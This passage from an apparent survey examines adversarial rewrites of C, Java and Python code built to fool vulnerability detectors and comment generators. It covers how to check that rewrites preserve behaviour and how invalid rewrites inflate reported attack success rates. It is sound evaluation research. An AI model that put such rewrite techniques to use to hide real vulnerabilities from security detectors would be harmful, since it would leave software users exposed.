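If a fraction p of all the rewritten files were broken, a random sample of 100 would contain no broken files with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a failure rate above 3% is unlikely. A rate of 1% is compatible with the result, since it would produce a clean sample 37% of the time.

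The 3% limit applies to all types of rewrite combined. *NatGVD* has seven basic rules, so an even split would give each rule about 14 files. By the same reasoning, finding all 14 files correct would only rule out a failure rate above 19% for that rule.

The calculation also assumes that the readers notice every fault. If they notice half, the limit for the whole sample rises from 3% to about 6%. These two readers had helped to develop the attack and expected its output to be correct. To check some of the files, they also needed details that are easy to overlook. For example, one rule splits a long expression into steps, such as `int temp_1 = cbp >> temp_0;`, and a reader has to know the type of `cbp` to tell whether an `int` can hold the result. Mixing in rewrites with known faults, without telling the readers which ones, would measure how many faults they miss.

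If breaking a program also shifts the model's answer, broken programs will be more common among successful attacks than in a random sample of everything the attack generates. It would be better to draw the sample from the successful attacks.

### Strike's static rules

Rules can check every rewrite, which people rarely have time to do. *NatGVD* uses rules before making a change, to find places where the change is safe. For example, it does not reorder the condition `f() < x`, because `f` might modify `x`. Strike has a language model write its structural changes, so Duan and colleagues also check the finished result. They use syntax trees and a record of what the attack changed, and put each rewrite into one of three categories:

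| Rewrite | What the rules require | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting dead code | Original statements stay the same; new ones do not assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Replacing control structures | Conditions, bodies, side effects, loop updates and jumps correspond | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Reordering statements | The same statements appear equally often; apparent definitions and uses keep their order | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
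| Renaming | All occurrences in the scope change; no collision or capture results | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

A rewrite is "unverified" if the rules could not establish whether it preserves behaviour. No procedure can decide every case, so a check with only pass and fail categories would misclassify some of these rewrites. Counting them as passed would include programs that may be broken among the attack's successes, and counting them as failed would overstate how many are known to be invalid. Strike counts an attack as successful only if the rewrite passes, so unverified rewrites can't raise the attack's success rate. This matters most for control structures, where unverified rewrites outnumber failures three to one.

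A rewrite can pass static checks and still change the program's behavior. The rules for inserted code allow `int t = sum / n;` because the line assigns only to a new variable and calls nothing, but the division fails when `n` is zero. Reading `p->len` into a new variable is just as risky if `p` may be null. Strike's prompt encourages such lines by instructing the language model to use existing variables in read-only expressions where possible. The renaming rule can miss names used inside macros, because a syntax tree of unexpanded C code does not show what the macros contain.

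The runs on Juliet give a rough idea of how many faults the static rules miss. For CodeBERT, the published percentages imply that about 1,520 of the rewrites that Duan and colleagues could run had fooled the model. By their definition of success, all of these had passed the static rules, but about 19 (1.3%) changed the program's runtime verdict. The unresolved question about where the data came from also applies to this estimate.

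### Language models as judges

A language model can compare two functions even when they cannot be compiled, and it needs no rules for each kind of rewrite. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* with a benchmark called CETBench. Part of the benchmark pairs each Python solution to a programming problem with a copy that has one to five edits. Valid edits include negating an `if` condition while also swapping its branches, and invalid ones include negating the condition without swapping the branches.

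The models had to say whether the two programs were equivalent:

| Model | Broken rewrites that it recognised | Valid rewrites that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder called nearly everything equivalent, and Qwen2.5-Coder missed more than two thirds of the broken rewrites. GPT-5.1 was much better. If an attack produced 1,000 rewrites and 50 were broken, then at the rates in the table GPT-5.1 would reject about 47 of the broken ones and about 90 of the valid ones. It would be a good filter, since only about 0.4% of the accepted rewrites would be broken. But it would be a poor way to measure the failure rate, because it would reject 13.7% of the rewrites when only 5% are broken.

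The prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. When Oza and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its recognition of broken rewrites fell from 81.0% to 65.5%. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect with Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy rose from 88.02% to 99.60% on *SCRBench*, a benchmark of short Python functions with one to five changes each. On a subset with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, Qwen3-235B reached 99.69% with the best prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 98.16% with the same prompt. GPT-4.1-nano scored only 55.49% because it rejected most of the equivalent pairs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also describes language-model judges of code as sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the prompt.

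These scores probably overstate how useful a judge would be after testing. Both benchmarks include a broken rewrite only if it fails at least one test, so they exclude the faults that tests miss, which are the ones an evaluator most needs another check to catch. Many of the changes in *SCRBench* are also easy to spot. One swaps `+` with `-` and `*` with `/` throughout the program, which is far easier to notice than a captured variable.

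A judge can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.71% on equivalence, but when Saghatchian and colleagues asked it which change had altered a program's behaviour, it was right only 54.44% of the time.

C presents further difficulties. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) studies the use of models to detect equivalent mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change that makes no difference to behaviour. Manual analysis attributed 37 of the models' mistakes on C and Java to rules of the C language, mainly the side effects of `++` and `--`. Another 19 involved algebra, such as two different calculations that always give the same value.

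A more basic concern is that the judge is also a code model. An attack searches for rewrites that mislead such models, so a name that makes a vulnerability detector overlook a bug might also mislead the judge. The benchmarks do not test this, because their changes come from fixed rules rather than an adversarial search.

### A renaming proof that covers every program

Cohen's renaming tool for C comes with a proof that covers every input and every program the tool accepts. Cohen wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal argument. The proof relies on the definition of C in the verified compiler CompCert, which covers a large subset of the language.

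Let B(P) be the set of behaviours that a program P can show. If the tool renames the global variable x to y in P and returns Q without reporting an error, then

B(Q) = { b[x → y] : b ∈ B(P) }

Here b[x → y] is the behaviour b with the variable x renamed to y wherever it appears in CompCert's record of the run. Apart from this renaming, P and Q have the same possible behaviours.

Cohen first proves that every step in a run of P has a matching step in Q, so Q can do whatever P can. Cohen then notes that renaming y back to x in Q gives P again, so the same argument shows that P can do whatever Q can.

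B(P) includes runs that go wrong, so a renaming that the tool accepts can neither repair nor introduce a memory error under CompCert's definition of C. Evaluations of vulnerability detectors need this guarantee, which the weaker condition for compilers discussed earlier does not provide for programs that can go wrong.

The earlier caveats about libraries, inline assembly and preprocessing still apply. The theorem also does not cover the parser, the code that prints the result or the check that the new name is not a C keyword. The tool loses comments and layout, so its output is unsuitable as input for a code model. An attacker could still use it as a checker by renaming the variable in the original file and running the tool to see whether it accepts the same change.

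Writing such a proof takes expert work, but afterwards each renaming takes little more computation than parsing the program. However, every kind of rewrite needs its own proof, and this one covers global variables, whereas most attacks rename local ones. Cohen expects some parts, such as the correspondence between the states of the two programs, to be easy to reuse for other refactorings. Other parts depend on renaming being reversible and leaving control flow unchanged.

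### Comparing compiled code

Another method takes much less work and uses an ordinary compiler. Papadakis, Jia and colleagues developed it in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* to find equivalent mutants. It compiles the original and the mutant with optimisation turned on and compares the resulting files. If the files are identical, the two programs will run identically, but a difference is inconclusive because equivalent programs often compile to different instructions.

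The method found about 30% of the equivalent mutants that people had identified by hand in a set of C programs. It should do much better on renamed local variables, because compiled C code normally contains no local names unless the build includes debugging information. It would certify the change from `buffer` to `queue` in `buffer_empty`, but not Cohen's faulty renaming, because `y + y` and `y + x` compile to different instructions. The method compares programs after macro expansion, so it also covers macros like `mtime` and `FAIL` that mislead tools working on the source text.

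Code under `if (0)`, unused variables with constant values and extra brackets usually disappear during compilation too. Many conversions between `for` and `while` should also give identical compiled files, though this depends on the compiler. Renaming a global variable or function is harder to certify because its name stays in the compiled file for the linker. Inserting a line can cause a harmless difference if the program uses `assert`, which records line numbers.

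This check requires two compilations and a file comparison, but the researcher also needs the headers and a build configuration. The guarantee holds only for that compiler and configuration.

Comparing optimised builds can miss undefined behaviour that a rewrite introduces. If a rewrite adds the unused `int t = sum / n;`, the optimiser may remove the division, so the compiled files match even though the source now has undefined behaviour when `n` is zero. Comparing unoptimised builds as well reduces this risk. For renamed local variables, comparing unoptimised builds should normally be enough.

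### Translation validation

If the compiled files differ, a more powerful tool may still prove that the programs agree. Translation validation checks one translation of one program, which is easier than proving a compiler correct for all programs. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, describes a translation validation tool for LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. Alive2 takes two versions of a function in LLVM's intermediate representation, the form that the optimiser works on. It either proves that the second version is a correct replacement for the first or gives inputs for which it is not.

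Alive2 turns this question into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Take the faulty conversion of `if (n)` into a `switch` with a `case 1`. The original returns 10 when n ≠ 0, and the new version returns 10 when n = 1. They differ if

n ≠ 0 and n ≠ 1

A solver finds a value such as n = 2 immediately. It works on the condition itself rather than sampling inputs, so a rare difference isn't necessarily harder to find than a common one. It could find one of the 8 values of `len` that reveal the fault in the scaled version of `len + 8 > size`, although that version's floating-point arithmetic would slow the search.

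Lopes and Regehr check refinement instead of equivalence, because compilers may change a program's meaning in permitted ways. The new version must agree with the original wherever the original is well defined, but may do anything on inputs that cause undefined behaviour in the original. Checking refinement from the original to the new version would accept the rewrite that adds a range check before `a[x] = 0`, even though that rewrite removes the vulnerability.

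Running the check again with the two versions swapped solves this problem. The version with the range check is well defined for x = 42, so the version without it would have to match it there, but its behaviour is undefined and the second check fails. If both checks succeed, the two versions have undefined behaviour on the same inputs. They may still contain different bugs, since the definition treats a buffer overflow and a division by zero alike.

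The table shows what to expect from the two methods on rewrites discussed earlier. These are predictions from how the methods work, not experimental results:

| Rewrite | Comparing optimised files | Refinement in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| `buffer` becomes `queue` | Certified | Certified |
| `if (n)` becomes a `switch` with `case 1` | No answer | Rejected, for example with n = 2 |
| Unused `int t = sum / n;` at the start of `mean` | May be wrongly approved | Rejected with n = 0 |
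| A new range check before `a[x] = 0` | No answer | Rejected, for example with x = 42 |

For the last two rows, Alive2 would have to receive the code before optimisation, because the optimiser might already have removed the operation in question.

Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so with a limit of four it would miss a difference that first appears in the fifth. Pointers also take a lot of computation to handle. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that, without further information, a verifier has to assume that each memory operation could access any live object. This creates a large number of cases for the solver. According to its documentation, Alive2 does not support transformations that span several functions and may report false differences for them. It is therefore best suited to transformations that restructure branches,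 reorder statements or insert code within short functions that have few loops and pointers.

### Proving that loops agree

A proof about a loop does not have to unroll it. It can use a relational invariant, a statement about both programs that holds every time they reach the top of the loop. For the loop that adds up the non-negative elements of an array, a suitable invariant for the `for` version (1) and the `while` version (2) is

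i₁ = i₂ and sum₁ = sum₂

If one iteration always preserves this statement, it holds after any number of iterations. The faulty conversion with `continue` does not preserve it. When a[1] is −3 and both programs start an iteration with i = 1, the `for` loop increases i₁ to 2, while i₂ stays at 1.

Finding an invariant is usually the hard part of a proof, and language models can now help. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) asked five models to write proofs for 200 pairs of equivalent programs. A checker tested whether each step was valid and the steps fitted together, using a solver for the logical conditions. Evaluators only have to trust the checker, even though the models may make mistakes.

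The checker accepted 56.4% of the models' first attempts. When the models could revise their proofs using its error reports, the figure rose to about 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 94% without feedback.

A checked proof is worth more than a verdict, because a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. In one example, two programs compute part of an image pixel by pixel. One resets `x` and `y` at the end of each pixel, and the other resets them at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its explanation stated that `x` and `y` have the same values in both programs at the top of the outer loop. The values can differ between pixels, because only one program has already reset them. When it had to write a formal proof, Opus 5.5 found an invariant that handles this case separately.

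Wang and colleagues also asked the models to judge individual claims from their own proofs. The models agreed with the solver 98.82% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 99.98% of the time. However, the five models together accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted.

An accepted proof does not always cover every loop iteration, because a model can leave parts of the argument as assumptions for the solver, which, like Alive2, checks loops only up to a limit. GPT-6 Luna's accepted first attempts left 93.9% of the program statements to such assumptions, compared with 16.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The programs are also much simpler than real C code, with integer variables, conditions and loops but no pointers or function calls. The method would need to be extended considerably before it could certify rewrites of the functions in Devign.

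## How invalid rewrites distort attack success rates

Once a check has separated an attack's valid rewrites from its invalid ones, we can easily calculate how much of the reported success came from the invalid ones.

### Splitting the success rate

Suppose an attack ends with one rewrite for each input: the first that changed the model's answer or, if none did, the best it found. Let v be the share of these final rewrites that are valid. Let s_v be the share of the valid ones that made the model's answer wrong according to the original label, and s_i the same share for the invalid ones. Then

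raw = v·s_v + (1 − v)·s_i

confirmed = v·s_v

The raw rate is the usual attack success rate, which Yang and colleagues define without considering validity. The confirmed rate is also a share of all attacked inputs, but it counts a success only if the rewrite is valid.

Take v = 0.8, s_v = 0.4 and s_i = 0.9, and 100 attacked functions:

| Final rewrite | Functions | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 80 | 32 |
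| Invalid | 20 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 50 |

The raw rate is 50% and the confirmed rate is 32%. The other 18 successes are no evidence of a mistake.

A paper could also discard the 20 invalid rewrites and report 32 out of 80, or 40%. This figure, s_v, can make an attack look effective even when most of its rewrites are invalid. If 90 of an attack's 100 rewrites were invalid and 8 of the other 10 fooled the model, s_v would be 80% and the confirmed rate 8%.

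Papers differ in how they treat invalid rewrites when calculating attack success rates. Sun and colleagues count a renaming that does not compile as a failed attack and keep the function in the denominator. About 9% of the renamings in their compilation test did not compile, so the success rate in that test could not have exceeded about 91%. If they had dropped those functions, it could have reached 100%. When Duan and colleagues calculate rates for Strike, they exclude cases that they cannot compile or run.

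Invalid rewrites add (1 − v)·s_i to the raw rate, and this amount is at most 1 − v. For example, if the 100 hand-checked files from *NatGVD* are typical of its final rewrites, at most about 3% of those rewrites are invalid, so they add at most about 3 percentage points to the raw rate.

### Why a search collects broken programs

The share v has to describe the final rewrites. A sample of all the candidates that an attack generates can look much healthier. Suppose that 5% of candidates are invalid, and that an invalid candidate changes the model's answer 20% of the time, compared with 1% for a valid one. The attack tries candidates in random order and stops at the first success. For any one candidate,

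P(invalid and successful) = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0100

P(valid and successful) = 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095

The share of first successes that are invalid is therefore

0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0095) ≈ 51%

If 5% of candidates are broken programs, and broken candidates succeed 20% of the time while valid ones succeed 1% of the time, broken programs would make up about half of the attack's successes. Someone who inspected 100 random candidates would find only about five broken programs. If both kinds of candidate succeeded equally often, 5% of the successes would be invalid. A large difference in success rates is plausible in vulnerability detection, where a faulty rewrite may remove the bug.

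Real attacks such as ALERT and Strike build new candidates on the best variant so far rather than picking them at random. If that variant is broken, the candidates built on it are normally broken too.

Combining several attacks and counting an input as a success if any of them works is also a form of search. Sun and colleagues do this with five kinds of edit. When they optimised the edits against the vulnerability detector CodeAstra, at least one edit succeeded on 99.88% of the vulnerabilities the detector had originally found. Renaming was the only one of the five that caused compilation errors in their test. But adding an unused macro definition succeeded on 98.87% by itself, so faulty renamings added at most about one percentage point to the combined rate.

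### Checking during the search or afterwards

Suppose the 12th candidate rewrite of a function is invalid and changes the model's answer, and the 40th is valid and would also change it. An attack that doesn't check validity stops at the 12th. If the evaluator then discards that rewrite, the attack counts as a failure on this function, even though the 40th would have succeeded. An attack that checks candidates during the search rejects the 12th and succeeds at the 40th.

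The same assumptions as before (5% invalid, success rates of 20% and 1%, independent candidates) give these success rates:

| Maximum number of candidates | No check | Check after the search | Check during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.9% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 86.0% | 41.9% | 61.5% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 48.7% | 99.2% |

In a short search, the timing of the validity check hardly matters. A long search can find a valid rewrite that fools the model for nearly every function, but without checks along the way, it finds an invalid one first about half the time. Checking afterwards correctly measures how many valid successes the attack delivered, but it can greatly understate how easy the model is to fool.

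Checking every candidate may take too long. Du and colleagues found that ALERT queried the model 1,946 times per attack on average, and few researchers would want to compile and test a program that often for each input. A faster method is to check only the candidates that change the model's answer, and to continue searching whenever one fails the check. If the candidates are independent, this gives exactly the results in the last column and needs only about two checks per success. An attack that builds each rewrite on the previous one also has to check the intermediate variants it keeps, or it may modify a broken program for the rest of the search.

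During the search, Strike discards candidates that do not parse. It then applies its full static check to the final rewrite. If that rewrite fails, the attack on the function counts as failed, even if a longer search would have found a valid rewrite.

Another option is to test each kind of edit before the search begins. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) does this for edits to compiled programs by running the modified files in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and comparing their behaviour with the originals'. It uses harmless programs because malware may detect the sandbox and behave differently there. This takes little effort, since nobody has to check the attack's output, but it can miss faults that appear only in particular programs or combinations of edits.

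### Multiplying by a valid rate

An early attempt to correct for invalid rewrites came from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*. Their attack, ACCENT, renames identifiers to mislead models that write comments for code. They first measure how far the attack lowers the BLEU score of the comments:

relative degradation = (BLEU before − BLEU after) / BLEU before

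The valid rate is the share of rewrites that compile, and their success rate is the product:

success rate = relative degradation × valid rate

They compared ACCENT with random renaming and with an adapted version of MHM. These are their results for a Transformer model on Java code, with at most two identifiers renamed:

| Attack | Relative degradation | Valid rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
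| Random renaming | 38.58% | 30.82% | 11.89% |
| MHM, adapted | 64.72% | 100% | 64.72% |
| ACCENT | 70.32% | 100% | 70.32% |

The correction reduces random renaming's apparent effectiveness from more than half of ACCENT's to about a sixth. Its valid rate was similarly low in the other settings, between 27% and 31%. Relative degradation is an average loss of score, so the result is not a share of attacked inputs.

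A product can also be wrong when both factors are shares. Multiplying the raw success rate by v gives v·raw, which differs from the confirmed rate by

v·raw − confirmed = v(1 − v)(s_i − s_v)

The product is therefore correct if every rewrite is valid, or if valid and invalid rewrites succeed equally often. In the example with 100 functions, the product is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, but the confirmed rate is 32%. If invalid rewrites succeed less often than valid ones, the product is too low.

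Equal success rates are a reasonable guess for random renaming, which does not use the model's reactions to choose names. Even so, giving two variables the same name might confuse a model more than an ordinary renaming. After a guided search, there is little reason to expect equal rates. If a paper publishes only v and the raw rate, readers can still calculate limits:

max(0, raw + v − 1) ≤ confirmed ≤ min(raw, v)

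For the 100 functions, these limits are 30% and 50%. Researchers who still have the rewrites can avoid the problem by checking each success and counting only the valid ones.

### How the check affects the confirmed rate

Zhou and colleagues' valid rate measures only whether programs compile, so many faults go undetected. In one of their examples, probably a misprint, renaming a variable turns `int A=1; A++;` into `int B=1; B=B++;`. Both versions compile, but in Java `A` ends up as 2 and `B` as 1.

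They also give an example in which the correct answer changes although behaviour stays the same. A renaming turns `avg_velocity`, which returns `distance/time`, into `density`, which returns `mass/volume`. The calculation is identical, but the function needs a different comment. ACCENT tries to avoid such cases by choosing names close in meaning to the originals. Checking behaviour would not catch such a change, so in code summarisation a confirmed rate also needs evidence that the old summary still fits.

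For the 100 functions in the first example, error rates from earlier studies give a sense of how much the choice of check matters. The attack had 32 valid successes and 18 invalid ones:

| Check | Invalid successes accepted | Valid successes accepted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 32 | 50% |
| Compilation, with the detection rate for moved statements in commons-cli | about 16 | 32 | about 48% |
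| Tests, with the detection rate that Dristi and Dwyer measured | about 4 | 32 | about 36% |
| GPT-5.1 as judge, with its error rates on CETBench | about 1 | about 29 | about 30% |
| A perfect check | 0 | 32 | 32% |

These detection rates come from other programs and other kinds of rewrite, so the table is only an illustration. Still, it shows that two papers could report "confirmed" rates for the same attack that differ by 18 points. GPT-5.1 comes close to the correct total partly because its two kinds of error offset each other.

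Indirect evidence is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues applied their edits to 500 harmless functions and found that no detector changed its answer on a function it had called benign. They take this as evidence that their edits did not corrupt the labels. But the edits were designed to push detectors towards "benign", so the same result would be likely even if some edits removed vulnerabilities from other functions.

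### Strike's raw and confirmed rates

Duan and colleagues report both rates for the Strike attacks whose results they could check by running the programs. The last two columns below are further calculations from their figures, with s_v = confirmed / v and s_i = (raw − confirmed) / (1 − v):

| Model | Raw | Valid (v) | Confirmed | s_v | s_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 98.82% | 98.61% | 97.57% | 98.9% | 89.9% |
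| CodeGPT | 98.71% | 98.78% | 97.62% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CodeT5 | 97.83% | 98.39% | 96.35% | 97.9% | 91.9% |

The few invalid rewrites added only 1.1 to 1.5 points to the raw rate. They also succeeded less often than valid ones, the opposite of what the selection effect would produce, so the raw rate is slightly below s_v.

For CodeBERT, the percentages correspond to about 21 invalid rewrites, of which about 19 succeeded, so the lower rate comes from two failures. The static check may explain those failures, because the table counts a broken rewrite that fooled the model but failed this check as an unsuccessful attack. This counting rule lowers s_i by design, so the lower rate does not show that broken programs are harder for these models to misclassify.

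Invalid rewrites also had little room to inflate the success rate. Strike fooled these detectors on almost every function, and a search that nearly always succeeds with valid candidates seldom needs invalid ones. A weaker attack or a more robust model could give a different result. The uncertainty about which dataset Duan and colleagues used applies here too.

The confirmed rates exclude the roughly 12% of attacked functions for which the execution check gave no result. If all of those attacks had failed or broken the program, the confirmed rate for CodeBERT would be 97.57% × 88.29%, or about 86.1%. If all had been valid successes, it would be about 97.9%. The corresponding ranges are 86.1% to 97.9% for CodeGPT and 84.6% to 96.8% for CodeT5.

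### Did the rival attacks face the same checks?

Duan and colleagues compare Strike with four earlier attacks, including ALERT and CODA, but they describe passing the static check as a condition of success only for Strike. They ran the other attacks with the official code and default settings. The check also relies on Strike's record of its changes, which the other programs would not produce in the same form. The published comparison therefore appears to be between a partly checked success rate for Strike and unchecked rates for the others. The execution check covers only Strike.

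The difference in checking probably works against Strike. On vulnerability detection, Strike's attack success rate averaged 98.54% across the three models, while CODA's averaged 93.32%. Checking CODA's finished rewrites could only lower its rate, and CODA's printed rules for loops and `else if` branches can change a program's behaviour. Strike's lead therefore does not depend on lenient checking, although its true size is unknown.

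### Re-evaluations of published attacks

Research on attacking text classifiers shows how much an uneven standard can matter. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its verdict from positive to negative, which is a reasonable reading of the new text. When people rated whether such changes preserved the meaning, with 5 for strong agreement, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

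Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits on word and sentence similarity, using human judgments to set them, and added a grammar checker. They applied these constraints at every step of the search, and the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Not all of that drop came from invalid rewrites, because a stricter similarity limit also rejects some good synonyms.

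Morris and colleagues also found that differences in constraints had distorted the ranking of attacks. Earlier work had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, which had looser constraints, than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's was more successful.

Attacks on malware detectors are closer to attacks on code, because a modified program either still works or does not. *MAB-Malware* (2020) re-tested the edits in an earlier attack toolkit, Gym-Malware, by applying them one at a time to 50 malware samples and comparing the programs' behaviour in a sandbox. Only 93 of 253 edited files (36.76%) still worked as before. With MAB-Malware's more careful versions of the same edits, 217 of 225 (96.44%) did.

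Many of the failures probably had a common cause. Three different edits in Gym-Malware each left exactly 11 of 47 files working, and the researchers observed that merely rewriting a file with Gym-Malware's library could damage it. Their own version checks, for instance, that a file has room for another section header before adding a section.

Multiplying an attack's success rate by those percentages would not give its confirmed rate, because they describe single edits and a successful attack may use several. If each edit independently preserved behaviour 96.44% of the time, a chain of ten would do so about 70% of the time. *MAB-Malware* reduces this risk by removing every edit that a successful attack does not need.

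Comparable evidence for attacks on code models is scarce, because re-evaluations have mostly measured other properties. Du and colleagues re-ran five published kinds of attack and measured success, efficiency and similarity to the original code. They did not measure whether the rewritten programs behaved identically to the originals, although their definition of an adversarial example requires it. MHM had the highest average success rate, at 57.83%, and ALERT reached 20.32%. Without knowing what share of each attack's rewrites preserved behaviour, nobody can tell whether broken programs contributed to that difference. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) re-examined the output of four attacks, including ALERT and MHM, and found much of it unnatural, but unnatural code can still work correctly.

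The same practice continues in new attacks. The formula that defines the attack in *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) requires the program's function to stay the same. However, none of the paper's five evaluation metrics (success rate, loss of confidence, similarity, diversity and success per query) measures how often the rewrites meet that requirement.

### What a paper should report

Readers can interpret an attack success rate if the paper gives the following information:

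- **The definition of behaviour.** The paper should say what an observer records and on which inputs. If the correct answer depends on more than behaviour, as it does for summaries, the paper also has to explain why the original label still applies.
- **The check.** This includes the tools and settings, and whether the check ran during the search or afterwards. Trying the check on rewrites with known faults would show how many it misses.
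- **Coverage.** The paper should give the number of inputs that the check could not handle, with reasons, and count new compilation errors as failures.
- **The denominator.** All attacked inputs, all checked inputs and all valid rewrites give different rates.
- **Both rates.** The raw and confirmed rates should cover the same inputs and come with counts. Every attack in a comparison needs both, under the same check.

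In vulnerability detection, separating vulnerable from harmless functions would also help, because test runs are weaker evidence for the harmless ones. Duan and colleagues report raw success rates for each group but combine the groups in their execution check.
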